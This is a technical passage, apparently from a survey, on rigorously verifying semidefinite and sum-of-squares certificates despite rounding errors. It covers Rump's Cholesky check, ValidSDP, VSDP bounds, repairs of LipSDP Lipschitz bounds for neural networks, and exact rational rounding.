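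For w = 1 + 10⁻⁹, the second pivot is about −2 × 10⁻⁹, and the check rejects the false certificate, though a failed check does not always mean that a certificate is invalid. For w = 1 − 10⁻⁹, the check passes because the margin of 10⁻⁹ is more than a million times c. Double precision can therefore certify badly conditioned problems if the solver finds suitable matrices.

### Sums of squares

An SOS certificate must also reproduce the polynomial's coefficients, which a solver's matrix Q does only approximately. Roux's validation method first checks that every monomial of p occurs among the products of entries of z, because no correction to Q could supply a missing one. It then recomputes the largest coefficient error δ with interval or rational arithmetic and uses Rump's theorem to test whether Q − sδI is positive definite. If it is, some positive semidefinite matrix close to Q reproduces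 p exactly, so p is a sum of squares.

If the solver returns Q₁₂ = −2 and Q₃₃ = 3 + 10⁻⁸ for the earlier polynomial 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴, with the other entries exact, then δ = 10⁻⁸ and the method subtracts 3 × 10⁻⁸ from the diagonal. The pivots remain close to 2, 3 and 2.17, so the proof succeeds. With Q₁₂ = −3 and Q₃₃ = 5, the coefficients match exactly, but the last pivot is zero before any subtraction, so the method fails.

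For 1,000 monomials and δ = 10⁻⁸, the allowance sδ is a hundred thousand times larger than c. Rounding inside the check is therefore a minor concern for SOS certificates, and the solver's accuracy usually determines whether the check succeeds. Users can make success more likely by requesting this padding before the run. Roux notes that YALMIP includes a similar SOS validation but calls it unsound because it ignores the check's own rounding errors.

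Gan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation*, use Rump's theorem in a different way. They look for a polynomial h that is positive on one set and negative on another, and they ask the solver for h ≥ 1 on the first and h ≤ −1 on the second. A successful factorisation of the solver's matrix implies that adding a number 2β to its diagonal makes it positive semidefinite, with β around 10⁻¹⁰. They then prove that on the first set

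h ≥ 1 − γ₁δ − γ₂β,

where δ is the largest error in the solver's equations, and γ₁ and γ₂ depend on how large the polynomials become on the two sets. If both subtracted terms are below one half, h has the right sign despite the errors. The argument has a gap, though. Gan and colleagues assume that the factorisation succeeds, on the grounds that a solver's answer should count as positive semidefinite numerically. Running the factorisation would take very little time, and without it the proof is incomplete.

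### A machine-checked version

The proof of Rump's theorem takes six pages on paper, and a mistake in one constant could invalidate every result that relies on it. Roux therefore proved the theorem in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its logical rules. Martin-Dorel and Roux report that the formal proof is about 5,100 lines long.

They built the ValidSDP library on top of it. A user states a polynomial inequality in Coq and calls a single command, which sends the problem to an ordinary SDP solver, reads back z and Q, and runs the validation inside Coq. A bug in the solver can make the command fail, but it cannot make Coq accept a false inequality.

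Roux compared ValidSDP with other tools on 42 problems, allowing 900 seconds for each. The problems were bounds on polynomials, inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, and loop invariants. The 2023 row below comes from Martin-Dorel and Roux, who reprint the other tools' earlier times, so the newer times are not strictly comparable with those. "Heart", with eight variables, and "magnetism", with seven, are two of the polynomial bounds.

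| Tool | Problems proved | Heart | Magnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValidSDP, 2017 | 27 | 38 s | 4.7 s |
| ValidSDP, 2023 | 29 | 17 s | 5.2 s |
| Monniaux and Corbineau's tool (proofs not checked in Coq) | 20 | 269 s | 2.0 s |
| HOL Light with Taylor polynomials | 17 | 26 s | 16 s |
| PVS with Bernstein polynomials | 14 | 131 s | 246 s |
| NLCertify | 14 | – | 14.5 s |

Three of the 42 inequalities are false, and no tool proved any of them. The last three tools require every variable to lie in a given range, so they could not attempt some of the problems. The selection also favors ValidSDP, because every problem known to be feasible is strictly feasible. Tools based on exact fractions can sometimes prove inequalities that have no slack, but this set contains none to test them on.

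The 2017 version often took ten to fifty times as long as the same method outside Coq. Most of the extra time went into imitating floating-point operations with integers, which is about a thousand times slower than using the processor's own operations. Coq gained access to the processor's floating-point unit in 2019. For a matrix with 400 rows, the size of F for 200 neurons, this cut the positive-definiteness check from 89 seconds to 4.1. Compiling the check to machine code cut it further to 1.6 seconds.

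The faster version relies on more components being correct, including the processor and Coq's description of its arithmetic. Roux reports several bugs in the first four years, none caused by an error in Rump's theorem. One bug, which came from an interaction with a new array feature, made it possible to prove a false statement. The developers have fixed all the known bugs.

### Tests on control software

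Roux and colleagues also added the method to Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver. SMT solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, and engineers use them to verify software. For a controller, a typical task is to show that one pass through the control loop maps an ellipsoid of states into itself. On one example with three state variables, the solver Z3 ran for a few days without an answer, while the modified Alt-Ergo solved it in a fraction of a second.

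The table shows how many problems each solver proved. The first column covers control programs written in C with up to a dozen variables, and the second covers the same problems without the reasoning about computer memory. The total also includes 34 inequalities from other fields.

| Solver | C programs (67) | Arithmetic only (67) | Total (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-Ergo with both new methods | 63 | 67 | 163 |
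| Alt-Ergo with the floating-point check only | 63 | 67 | 163 |
| Alt-Ergo with rational rounding only | 13 | 15 | 36 |
| Original Alt-Ergo | 11 | 13 | 27 |
| Z3 | 0 | 25 | 47 |
| Yices2 | 0 | 25 | 47 |
| SMT-RAT | 0 | 18 | 39 |
| dReal | 0 | 13 | 38 |
| CVC4 | 0 | 14 | 25 |

dReal divides space into small boxes and checks each with interval arithmetic. To prove that one ellipsoid lies inside a slightly larger one, it has to fill the thin gap between them with boxes, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Cholesky check treats the whole ellipsoid at once. Roux attributes its success mainly to the slack in these inequalities, since engineers design controllers to tolerate small errors.

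Roux's earlier experiments are closer to stability certificates. He analysed eight stable linear systems from the literature, including a regulator, a low-pass filter and two oscillators, each in three versions: unchanged, with a reset, and with a saturation that limits one variable. For each of the 24 programs, his analyser used an SDP solver to choose the shape of an ellipsoid, computed its size, and then checked that the program's state could never leave it.

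The check succeeded in 22 of the 24 cases. Both failures were versions with a saturation. Roux attributes them to the heuristic that picks the ellipsoid's shape, which found no suitable one, so rounding in the check caused neither failure. Each check took at most 0.26 seconds and never more than about a sixth of the total analysis time. All three versions of the least stable system passed, even though the largest eigenvalue of its matrix has an absolute value of 0.999.

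These results are encouraging for neural certificates, but the programs had at most seven variables and their only nonlinearity was a saturation. A neural LMI has to cover every activation function in the slope class, which can leave much less margin than a linear system of the same size.

### Cost and missed certificates

Cholesky factorisation of an s×s matrix takes about s³/6 multiplications and as many additions. For the 200×200 matrix of a 100-neuron network, that is about 1.3 million of each, which takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds at most. An interior-point solver factorises matrices of this size and larger in every iteration, so the check adds almost nothing to the time spent finding the certificate.

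The constant c grows roughly with the square of the number of rows if the diagonal entries stay the same size. At 20,000 rows with diagonal entries of 1, c would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is larger than a typical solver tolerance. This is not yet a practical problem, because P alone would have 50 million unknowns, far more than current SDP solvers can handle.

Certificates with no margin are a more serious limitation. The valid certificates for w = 1 at ρ = 1 all have a singular F, so subtracting any positive c gives a negative pivot. More digits make c smaller but never zero. Alt-Ergo's results on standard competition problems show how much this can matter. On 6,549 problems about real numbers, the modified version proved 4,029, while Z3 proved 5,355. The most common cause of failure that Roux observed for the floating-point check was an SDP without a strictly feasible solution. One of the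 competition problems essentially asks for a proof that

y(2 + 2d − y) ≤ 1 + d(2 + d) + x².

The right-hand side minus the left is (y − d − 1)² + x², so the inequality is true. But the two sides are equal at d = 1, y = 2 and x = 0, which leaves no slack for rounding errors, so only exact arithmetic can prove it.

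## Verified bounds on the optimal value

Some certificates give an upper bound on a quantity such as a Lipschitz constant or a gain, and the solver minimises that bound. Errors in these certificates are often easier to fix than errors in a stability proof at a fixed rate, because increasing the solver's bound slightly may make it valid. But a proof is still needed that the increase is large enough.

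### Weak duality

Take an SDP in equality form: minimise tr(CQ) subject to tr(AᵢQ) = aᵢ and Q ⪰ 0. For any numbers y₁, …, yₘ, define the slack matrix

Z = C − y₁A₁ − … − yₘAₘ.

Every feasible Q then satisfies

tr(CQ) − (a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ) = tr(ZQ).

If Z ⪰ 0, the right-hand side is never negative, so a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ is a lower bound on the optimum (weak duality). The condition Z ⪰ 0 must hold exactly, but y does not have to be optimal, since a worse y gives a looser bound that is still valid. Any exactly feasible Q gives an upper bound on the optimum.

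A Lipschitz certificate needs only the lower bound. Its unknowns, the squared Lipschitz bound γ and the multipliers, correspond to y, and its matrix inequality corresponds to Z ⪰ 0. Minimising γ is the same as maximising −γ, so a lower bound in the notation above gives a safe value of γ. A feasible Q would show only how far that value is from the smallest one the method could give.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes several fast methods that construct a feasible point for the Lipschitz matrix inequality without solving the full SDP. Their bounds are valid but usually looser than the full SDP's.

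### Paying for a negative eigenvalue

The y that a solver returns often gives a Z with a slightly negative eigenvalue. In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil derive a bound that still holds in that case. They recompute Z in interval arithmetic and prove a lower bound d on its smallest eigenvalue. They also need an upper bound q, known in advance, on the eigenvalues of every feasible Q.

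If Z has s rows, eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₛ and unit eigenvectors v₁, …, vₛ, then

tr(ZQ) = μ₁v₁ᵀQv₁ + … + μₛvₛᵀQvₛ.

Each number vₖᵀQvₖ lies between 0 and q, so each term is at least min(0, d)·q. Therefore

optimum ≥ a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ + s·min(0, d)·q.

The last term accounts for the violation. With 200 rows, d = −10⁻⁹ and q = 10, it is −2 × 10⁻⁶. If Z passes the definiteness check, the term is zero. The data may also be intervals, and the bound then holds for every problem within them. This would cover a network whose weights are known only to a few digits.

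A bound on the trace of Q can give a smaller correction than a bound on its eigenvalues, because tr(ZQ) is also at least min(0, d)·tr(Q). *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) uses this trace bound for robustness verification. Its matrix has N + 1 rows and diagonal entries of at most 1, so the trace is at most N + 1 and the correction is N + 1 times the violation. An eigenvalue bound of N + 1 alone would give a correction of (N + 1)² times the violation.

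Jansson and colleagues implemented their method in VSDP, a Matlab package that calls an ordinary solver and then processes its answer. Jansson (2022), in *VSDP 2020 manual*, demonstrates it on a problem with a 3×3 matrix and an optimal value of exactly −0.5. The solver SeDuMi finished normally and reported a dual value of −0.4999968, which is above the optimum and so is not a valid lower bound. With q = 10⁵, VSDP returned a valid bound of −0.500087. The violation was below 10⁻⁹, but multiplying it by q lowered the bound by about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The largest eigenvalue of the optimal Q is about 5,000, so a smaller q would have given a tighter bound.

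### When no bound on Q is known

Without a finite q, a negative d gives no finite bound, so VSDP has to prove that Z ⪰ 0. If the solver's y fails this check, VSDP replaces C with C − εI and solves again, which tightens the constraint to Z ⪰ εI. The first ε is twice the violation. If the new y also fails, VSDP adds four times the new violation to ε, then eight times the next, and so on. It stops when Z, computed with the original C, passes the check, when the solver can no longer solve the perturbed problem, or when it reaches its limit on attempts.

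In the 3×3 example, one extra solve gave a lower bound of −0.5000036, about 24 times closer to the optimum than the bound with q = 10⁵. Jansson and colleagues advise users to leave q infinite if the only alternative is an unreasonably large guess.

An upper bound takes more work, because Q has to satisfy the equations exactly. VSDP fixes most entries of the solver's Q and solves for the remaining m with interval methods. This gives a matrix of intervals guaranteed to contain an exact solution. VSDP then checks that every symmetric matrix within those intervals is positive semidefinite. If some are not, it solves the problem again with the constraint Q ⪰ εI.

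The way a user enters a problem can also make these checks fail. Some solvers accept only nonnegative variables, so users write a free variable as the difference of two nonnegative ones. On the y side, this replaces an equation with two opposite inequalities, and no point can satisfy both strictly. Härter, Jansson and Lange (2012), in *VSDP*, tested nine benchmark problems from a related class, second-order cone programs, with and without this splitting. VSDP found a finite lower bound for all nine without the splitting and for none with it.

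A stability LMI can have the same problem if a user enters the normalisation tr(P) = 1 as two inequalities. Using the equation to eliminate one diagonal entry of P avoids this problem.

### Results on benchmark problems

SDPLIB is a collection of 92 SDPs from control, graph theory, structural design and other fields. Freund and colleagues studied 85 of them, leaving out four infeasible problems and three that were too large for SDPT3. They classified 32 of these as ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make the problem or its dual infeasible.

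Jansson and colleagues ran VSDP on the same 85 problems, with SDPT3 as the solver. For every problem, VSDP computed a rigorous lower bound and proved that the matrix inequality in y was strictly feasible. The upper bound was infinite for all 32 ill-posed problems and for one badly conditioned problem. The other 52 problems had finite upper and lower bounds.

An infinite upper bound is appropriate for these ill-posed problems. Arbitrarily small changes to the data can leave each of them with no feasible Q, which would invalidate any finite upper bound. The solver, SDPT3, gave much less indication of trouble and printed no warning for 27 of the 32. In another version of the 3×3 problem, with an optimum of 0, SDPT3 finished normally and reported primal and dual values of about −0.99 and −0.98. VSDP's lower bound of −0.984 was correct but far from the optimum, and its infinite upper bound showed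 that something was wrong.

The ill-posed group included 13 of the 15 H∞ control problems. This fits Waki and Sebe's result that an H∞ matrix inequality can be strictly feasible while its dual is not. The pattern is also favorable for certificates, because the matrices that make up a proof belong to the side of the primal-dual pair where VSDP succeeded every time. The count of 32 ill-posed problems may be slightly too high, because Härter and colleagues later obtained finite upper bounds for one of the 13, hinf9, with all four solvers they tried.

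The lower bound took a median of 4.5% of the solver's time to compute, and the upper bound 2.4 times the solver's time. On one of the largest problems, with a matrix of 1,001 rows, the solver took 3,688 seconds, the lower bound 45 and the upper bound 6,593. For the well-posed problems, the median relative distance between the two bounds was 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. Eleven control problems had much larger distances, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.9 × 10⁻². In the 2012 tests, which used the solver SDPA, the distances for all eleven were at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

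The 2012 tests also show how much the results depend on the solver. The figures below cover SDPLIB, but the distances include only the well-posed problems.

| Solver | Median distance between bounds | Largest distance | Lower bound: time relative to solver | Upper bound: time relative to solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPT3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 2.04 |
| SeDuMi | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
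| SDPA | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| CSDP | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.55 | 1.00 |

SDPT3 and SDPA usually returned a y that passed the check immediately, so the lower bound took almost no extra computation. With SeDuMi and CSDP, VSDP often had to solve a perturbed problem first. This is a reason to prefer SDPT3 or SDPA for proofs that rely on a matrix inequality.

VSDP has also handled large practical problems. VSDP's *Numerical Results* reports rigorous solutions for 22 of 26 structural optimisation problems, using SeDuMi as the solver. Härter and colleagues had reported solutions for 24 of the 26 in 2012. The largest problem solved has 1,800 equations and about 13 million variables. VSDP also found rigorous bounds for 46 of 47 quantum chemistry problems. The remaining problem has inconsistent data.

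### Repairing a Lipschitz bound

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, the standard SDP for Lipschitz bounds. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, and activation slopes between 0 and 1. Let d be the difference between two inputs and η the difference between the hidden layer's outputs. LipSDP asks for the smallest γ such that

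G = [[γI, −W₀ᵀΛ], [−ΛW₀, 2Λ − W₁ᵀW₁]] ⪰ 0

for some nonnegative diagonal Λ. Fazlyab and colleagues write the condition with the opposite sign. The matrix is the stability matrix F with γI in place of ρ²P, and W₁ᵀW₁ in place of P. The same slope argument as before gives |W₁η|² ≤ γ|d|², so √γ is a Lipschitz bound.

γ appears only in the input block, in the upper left. Call the lower right block H = 2Λ − W₁ᵀW₁. If H is positive definite, the Schur complement, which eliminates η from the quadratic form, shows that G ⪰ 0 exactly when

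γ ≥ the largest eigenvalue of W₀ᵀΛH⁻¹ΛW₀.

We can then discard the solver's γ, keep its Λ, and compute a valid γ from this formula in interval arithmetic. But if H has a negative eigenvalue, no γ is large enough, because setting d = 0 and η to the corresponding eigenvector makes the quadratic form negative for every γ. If H has a zero eigenvalue, no γ works either, unless the off-diagonal block vanishes on the eigenvector.

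A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows both outcomes. Let both input weights be 1 and the output weights 1 and 10⁻⁵. The best possible γ is 1.00001², or about 1.00002, with λ₁ = 1.00001 and λ₂ ≈ 10⁻⁵. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ could return γ = 1, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. Then

H = [[1, −10⁻⁵], [−10⁻⁵, −10⁻¹⁰]],

which has a negative eigenvalue, so raising γ can't help.

Raising λ₂ to 10⁻⁵ before applying the formula makes H positive definite and gives γ ≈ 1.00002, almost exactly the optimum. H becomes positive definite once λ₂ exceeds 10⁻¹⁰, but at λ₂ = 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ it is still nearly singular, and the formula gives γ ≈ 51. The resulting Lipschitz bound of 7.1 is valid but about seven times too large.

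The method of Jansson and colleagues suggests another repair that leaves Λ alone. Each hidden output changes by no more than its input, so |η| ≤ ‖W₀‖·|d|, where ‖W₀‖ is the largest singular value of W₀. This is the advance bound that the method needs. If the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least −e, the quadratic form is at least −e(|d|² + |η|²), and therefore

(Lipschitz constant)² ≤ γ + e(1 + ‖W₀‖²).

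For the solver's original answer, e is about 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ and ‖W₀‖² is 2, so the squared bound is 1.0000213. Increasing γ cannot make this answer feasible, but the answer still gives a proven bound within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the best one. This requires only that the multipliers are nonnegative and that e is a proven bound.

### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, H contains a block for each layer and coupling terms between neighbouring layers. A repair can start at the last layer and raise its multipliers until its block is positive definite. It then works backwards, raising each earlier layer's multipliers until that layer's Schur complement is positive definite, and finally raises γ.

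The cost is easiest to see in a version that *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) uses for other kinds of activation. With γ for the squared bound, W₁ to Wₗ for the weights and T₁ to Tₗ₋₁ for the multiplier matrices, the condition splits into separate blocks:

W₁ᵀT₁W₁ − γI ⪯ 0, W₂ᵀT₂W₂ − T₁ ⪯ 0, …, WₗᵀWₗ − Tₗ₋₁ ⪯ 0.

γ can repair only the block that contains it. If the last block has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁹, adding 10⁻⁹I to Tₗ₋₁ fixes it, but this can raise the eigenvalues of the block before by up to 10⁻⁹‖Wₗ₋₁‖². With weight matrices of norm 2, the correction can grow fourfold at each layer. After ten layers, γ may have to rise by about 0.001.

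*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP with γ in the output corner of the matrix and the identity in the input block. In this version, raising γ can repair a certificate only if the part of the matrix for the input and hidden layers is positive definite. Repairing a published certificate therefore requires knowing which version of LipSDP the solver used.

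Fazlyab and colleagues also split very deep networks into shorter ones and multiply the Lipschitz bounds of the pieces. The product is a valid bound if every factor is valid, so the bound for each piece needs its own check.

None of these checks can detect an error in the theorem. The variant that Fazlyab and colleagues describe as their most accurate also allows multipliers that link pairs of neurons, but the lemma that justifies these multipliers is false. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs 1 and 0 in one case, and 0 and −1 in the other. Both inputs differ by 1 between the cases, but the first neuron's output differs by 1 and the second's by 0. The expression that is nonnegative according to the lemma equals −2 when the multiplier linking the two neurons is 1 and the others are zero. Diagonal multipliers remain valid because each concerns a single neuron.

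### Unrolled recurrent networks

RNN-SDP, the method of Hamelbeck and Schiffer from September 2025, applies LipSDP with diagonal multipliers to a recurrent network with hidden state h and inputs x₁, …, x_N:

hₜ = φ(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b), with output y_N = W_out h_N + b_out.

The certificate treats the N inputs and the initial state h₀ as one long input, and h₁ to h_N as the hidden layers. Including h₀ matters when a controller restarts its model often, because errors in the initial state then don't have time to fade. γ appears only in the block for x₁, …, x_N and h₀, where it multiplies the identity. The hidden block has 2Λₜ on its diagonal for each step before the last and 2Λ_N − W_outᵀW_out for the last step. Its off-diagonal blocks linking neighbouring steps are −ΛₜW_h and its transpose.

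This bounds only the change in the final output. To cover a whole sequence, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve one SDP for each length from 1 to N and take the largest bound. All N bounds then need checking, since an invalid one could make the maximum too low.

Take one neuron with W_h = 0.9, the other weights equal to 1, and N = 2. The best γ is 0.9⁴ + 0.9² + 1 = 2.4661, with λ₁ ≈ 1.3625 and λ₂ = 1. The hidden block is

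[[2λ₁, −0.9λ₂], [−0.9λ₂, 2λ₂ − 1]],

and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.62, so solver errors are very unlikely to make it indefinite. Suppose someone rounds the certificate to λ₁ = 1.36, λ₂ = 1 and γ = 2.46. It is now invalid, because γ is below the true optimum. But the Schur complement gives a valid γ of about 2.466105 for the rounded multipliers, only 5 × 10⁻⁶ above the optimum. The optimal multipliers minimise γ, so a small error in them raises it only in proportion to the square of the error.

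The repair with an advance bound also works here, and its price need not grow with the length of the sequence. Let α = ‖W_h‖ and β = ‖W_x‖. Between two runs, the difference in the hidden state at each step is at most α times the previous difference plus β times the difference in the current input. If α < 1, adding up the squares over all steps gives

(Lipschitz constant)² ≤ γ + e(1 + (α² + β²)/(1 − α)²),

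where −e is again a proven lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix. For the single neuron, the factor multiplying e is 182, so a violation of 10⁻⁸ adds less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the squared bound, whether the sequence has ten steps or ten thousand. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained their networks until ‖W_h‖ was below 1, so the formula applies to them. For a network with α above 1, a bound of this kind can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and repairing the multipliers is the better option.

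## Exact rational checking and rounding

The stored values of W, P, Λ and ρ are rational numbers, so a program using rational arithmetic can compute every entry of F without rounding error. It can then decide in finitely many steps whether F ⪰ 0, without a numerical tolerance.

For the neuron with w = 9/10 and P = Λ = ρ = 1,

F = [[1, −9/10], [−9/10, 1]].

A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when all its leading minors, the determinants of the 1×1, 2×2 and larger blocks in its upper left corner, are positive. Here they are 1 and 1 − 81/100 = 19/100, so the certificate is valid for the decimal number 0.9. A computer stores this weight as 8,106,479,329,266,893 divided by 2⁵³, which makes the second minor a fraction with a 32-digit numerator and the denominator 2¹⁰⁶. Its value is still positive, at about 0.19.

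### Factorising with fractions

For larger matrices, it is quicker to use LDLᵀ factorisation, a version of Cholesky without square roots. It writes M as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. The algorithm takes M₁₁ as the first pivot, replaces every entry Mᵢⱼ outside the first row and column with Mᵢⱼ − Mᵢ₁M₁ⱼ/M₁₁, and repeats this on the smaller matrix that remains. The pivots are the diagonal entries of D, and

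xᵀMx = D₁₁(Lᵀx)₁² + … + Dₛₛ(Lᵀx)ₛ².

M is positive semidefinite if no pivot is negative and every zero pivot has only zeros in the rest of its row. When the algorithm finds such a row, it moves on to the next one. A nonzero entry in the same row as a zero pivot would prove that M has a negative eigenvalue.

The rule for zero pivots lets the check accept certificates with no margin. For the neuron with w = 1 and P = Λ = 1, the pivots are 1 and 0, so the certificate passes. With P = 1 + 2⁻²⁷, where floating-point Cholesky wrongly succeeded, the second pivot is about −2⁻⁵⁴ and the certificate fails. For the two-neuron rotation with entries of exactly 3/5 and 4/5, the pivots are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so P = Λ = I is valid. With the stored weights, the third pivot is −4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the check correctly rejects the same P and Λ.

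Exact factorisation is slow because the fractions get longer at every step. *Sums of Squares in Macaulay2* (Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo, 2018) gives an example of a 3×3 matrix whose entries have denominators of at most 40, but whose last pivot is 231,773/344,000. The k-th pivot is the k-th leading minor divided by the one before. If every entry of M is a multiple of 2⁻ᵇ, the k-th minor is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏᵇ, so the length of the numbers grows in proportion to k.

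For a network of 100 neurons, F has 200 rows, and an entry of ρ²P can take about 160 bits. The last minors would then have around 32,000 bits. The factorisation takes over a million multiplications, so with numbers this long it would probably take several minutes instead of a few milliseconds.

Rounding P and Λ to shorter fractions beforehand saves much of this time. Any nearby values will work as long as the program rebuilds F from them. If the margin is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and W stretches no vector, rounding all entries of P and Λ to 25 binary places moves the eigenvalues of F by at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so F stays positive definite. One can also round ρ up to a short fraction such as 99/100, which only weakens the claim. The weights cannot be rounded, because the proof is about them.

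### Rounding onto the equations

Rounding the entries of a sum-of-squares matrix Q one by one generally breaks the equations for the polynomial's coefficients. Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo published a remedy in 2008. As Cifuentes and colleagues describe it, the method has two steps, followed by an exact check:

1. Round the entries of the solver's Q to nearby fractions.
2. Project the result onto the equations, which means moving to the closest matrix that satisfies them. If the equations have rational coefficients, this matrix is rational too.
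3. Use exact LDLᵀ factorisation to check that the new matrix is positive semidefinite.

Their example is the polynomial

2x⁴ + 2x³y − 2x²y² + 5y⁴,

which differs from Roux's earlier example only in the coefficient of x²y². With z = (x², xy, y²), the equations fix every entry of Q except Q₁₃ and Q₂₂, which must satisfy 2Q₁₃ + Q₂₂ = −2. Suppose a solver returns Q₁₃ = −2.0749 and Q₂₂ = 2.1499, with the other entries correct. The left-hand side is then −1.9999.

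Rounding to one decimal gives −2.1 and 2.1, which makes the left-hand side −2.1. The projection spreads the missing 0.1 evenly over the three matrix entries involved (Q₁₃ occurs twice in a symmetric matrix). This gives Q₁₃ = −31/15 and Q₂₂ = 32/15, which satisfy the equation exactly. When the factorisation starts from y², the pivots are 5, 32/15 and 24,373/36,000. All are positive, so the polynomial is a sum of squares.

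Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's Q, and δ the distance from Q to the nearest matrix that satisfies the equations, measured in the Frobenius norm. The method is certain to succeed if the rounding error is smaller than

√(λ² − δ²).

The first step, from Q to the nearest matrix that satisfies the equations, has length δ. The second step, from there to the final matrix, is perpendicular to the first and no longer than the rounding error, τ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total change is at most √(δ² + τ²). If this is smaller than λ, no eigenvalue can become negative.

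In the example, λ is about 0.46, δ is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ and τ is about 0.06. Even rounding to whole numbers would be safe, with an error of 0.18. It gives Q₁₃ = −2 and Q₂₂ = 2, and a proof short enough to check by hand:

5(y² − (2/5)x²)² + 2(xy + x²/2)² + (7/10)x⁴.

The condition can hold only if λ exceeds δ. When it holds, an exact certificate exists near Q, even if no one computes it. Roux's floating-point validation relies on a similar fact. Rational rounding has the advantage of producing explicit fractions, which a reader can check without trusting floating-point code. Users of the Macaulay2 package have to check whether the returned matrix is rational, because the package returns the floating-point matrix if the rounding fails.

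### Solutions on the boundary

If every solution is singular, λ is close to zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The projection usually makes eigenvalues that should be zero slightly negative. *Exact Semidefinite Programming Bounds for Packing Problems* (Dostert, de Laat and Moustrou, 2020) solves this problem for questions such as how many points fit on a sphere if any two must be at least 60° apart. Any upper bound below N + 1 proves that at most N points fit, and a rounded interior solution can supply such a bound. Proving that the best arrangement is unique requires a solution whose value is exactly N, which may lie on the boundary.

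Other fields need exact optimal values too. *Sum-of-Squares proofs of logarithmic Sobolev inequalities on finite Markov chains* (Faust and Fawzi, 2022) uses rational arithmetic to verify bounds on a constant that controls how fast a random process settles down. The paper gives the constant's exact value for random walks on odd cycles of 5 to 21 points. Among odd cycles, the value was previously known only for five points.

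Dostert and colleagues add the known optimal value as an extra equation and solve the problem without an objective. The solver then approaches a solution with as few zero eigenvalues as possible. They then find the kernel, the set of vectors v that the exact solution X must map to zero, and add the equations Xv = 0. Any rounded matrix that satisfies these equations has the required zero eigenvalues, and its other eigenvalues stay positive if the rounding is fine enough.

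The difficult part is finding the exact kernel from approximate vectors. For the two-neuron rotation, the kernel of F consists of all vectors (x, Wx), which form a plane in four dimensions. A numerical routine returns two perpendicular vectors in this plane, pointing in arbitrary directions, so rounding their entries to simple fractions would be pointless. But every vector (x₁, x₂, η₁, η₂) in the plane satisfies

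3x₁ − 4x₂ − 5η₁ = 0 and 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5η₂ = 0.

The LLL algorithm, which searches for integer combinations with small coefficients that come close to zero, can recover such relations from the numerical vectors. Requiring F to be zero on the plane then forces P and Λ to be the same multiple of the identity, which gives the valid certificate.

The search for integer relations needs many correct digits because unrelated numbers can come very close to satisfying one by coincidence. With 20 numbers of size about one and coefficients of up to three digits, there are around 10⁶⁶ combinations, and the smallest accidental sums are around 10⁻⁶⁰. Double precision provides 16 digits, and only half of those may be correct when the solution is nearly singular. Dostert and colleagues therefore use SDPA-GMP, a high-precision version of SDPA.

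Some boundary solutions contain irrational numbers. For the neuron with w = 0.9 and Λ = ρ = 1, the smallest valid P is 1 − √19/10. A program can still compute exactly with numbers of the form a + b√19, where a and b are fractions. Sums, products and quotients of these numbers have the same form, and when a and b have opposite signs, comparing a² with 19b² determines the sign of the number. With this P, the determinant of F is 1 − 19/100 − 81/100 = 0, so the optimum has an exact certificate.

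Numbers of this kind form a quadratic field. To find kernel relations in such a field, Dostert and colleagues give LLL two copies of the numerical vectors, one of them multiplied by the square root. They have to know in advance which square root to use, and in their problems it follows from the geometry. For eight points on an ordinary sphere, they found an exact solution containing √2.

Their hardest case was a set of 183 points on a hemisphere in eight dimensions, which they proved to be the only optimal arrangement apart from rotations. Symmetry reduced its SDP from 110,376 variables to 37,651. The largest linear system in the paper took up to eight hours to solve exactly on a desktop computer. The final check is also exact and computes each matrix's characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the eigenvalues. If the signs of the coefficients alternate, ignoring zeros, no eigenvalue is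 negative. A wrong guess about the kernel can therefore make the method fail, but it can't produce a false proof.

*Conic Optimization for Extremal Geometry* (Vallentin, October 2025), a survey, describes a version that uses facial reduction. After LLL finds the kernel, a change of coordinates restates the problem with smaller matrices, for which the solution is positive definite. Rounding and an exact least-squares calculation then produce an exact solution, much as in Peyrl and Parrilo's method. This solution can usually be written with fractions or numbers containing √2. Theoretical results on generic SDPs suggest that exact solutions could be far more complicated, and Vallentin says that researchers do not yet understand well when and why the rounding succeeds.

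The high symmetry of packing problems may partly explain why short integer relations appear in their kernels. Trained weights have no such symmetry, so there is little reason to expect these relations in the kernel of a trained network's F. The method looks more promising for networks whose designers chose exact weights, such as those that implement rotations or perfect integrators.

### When no rational solution exists

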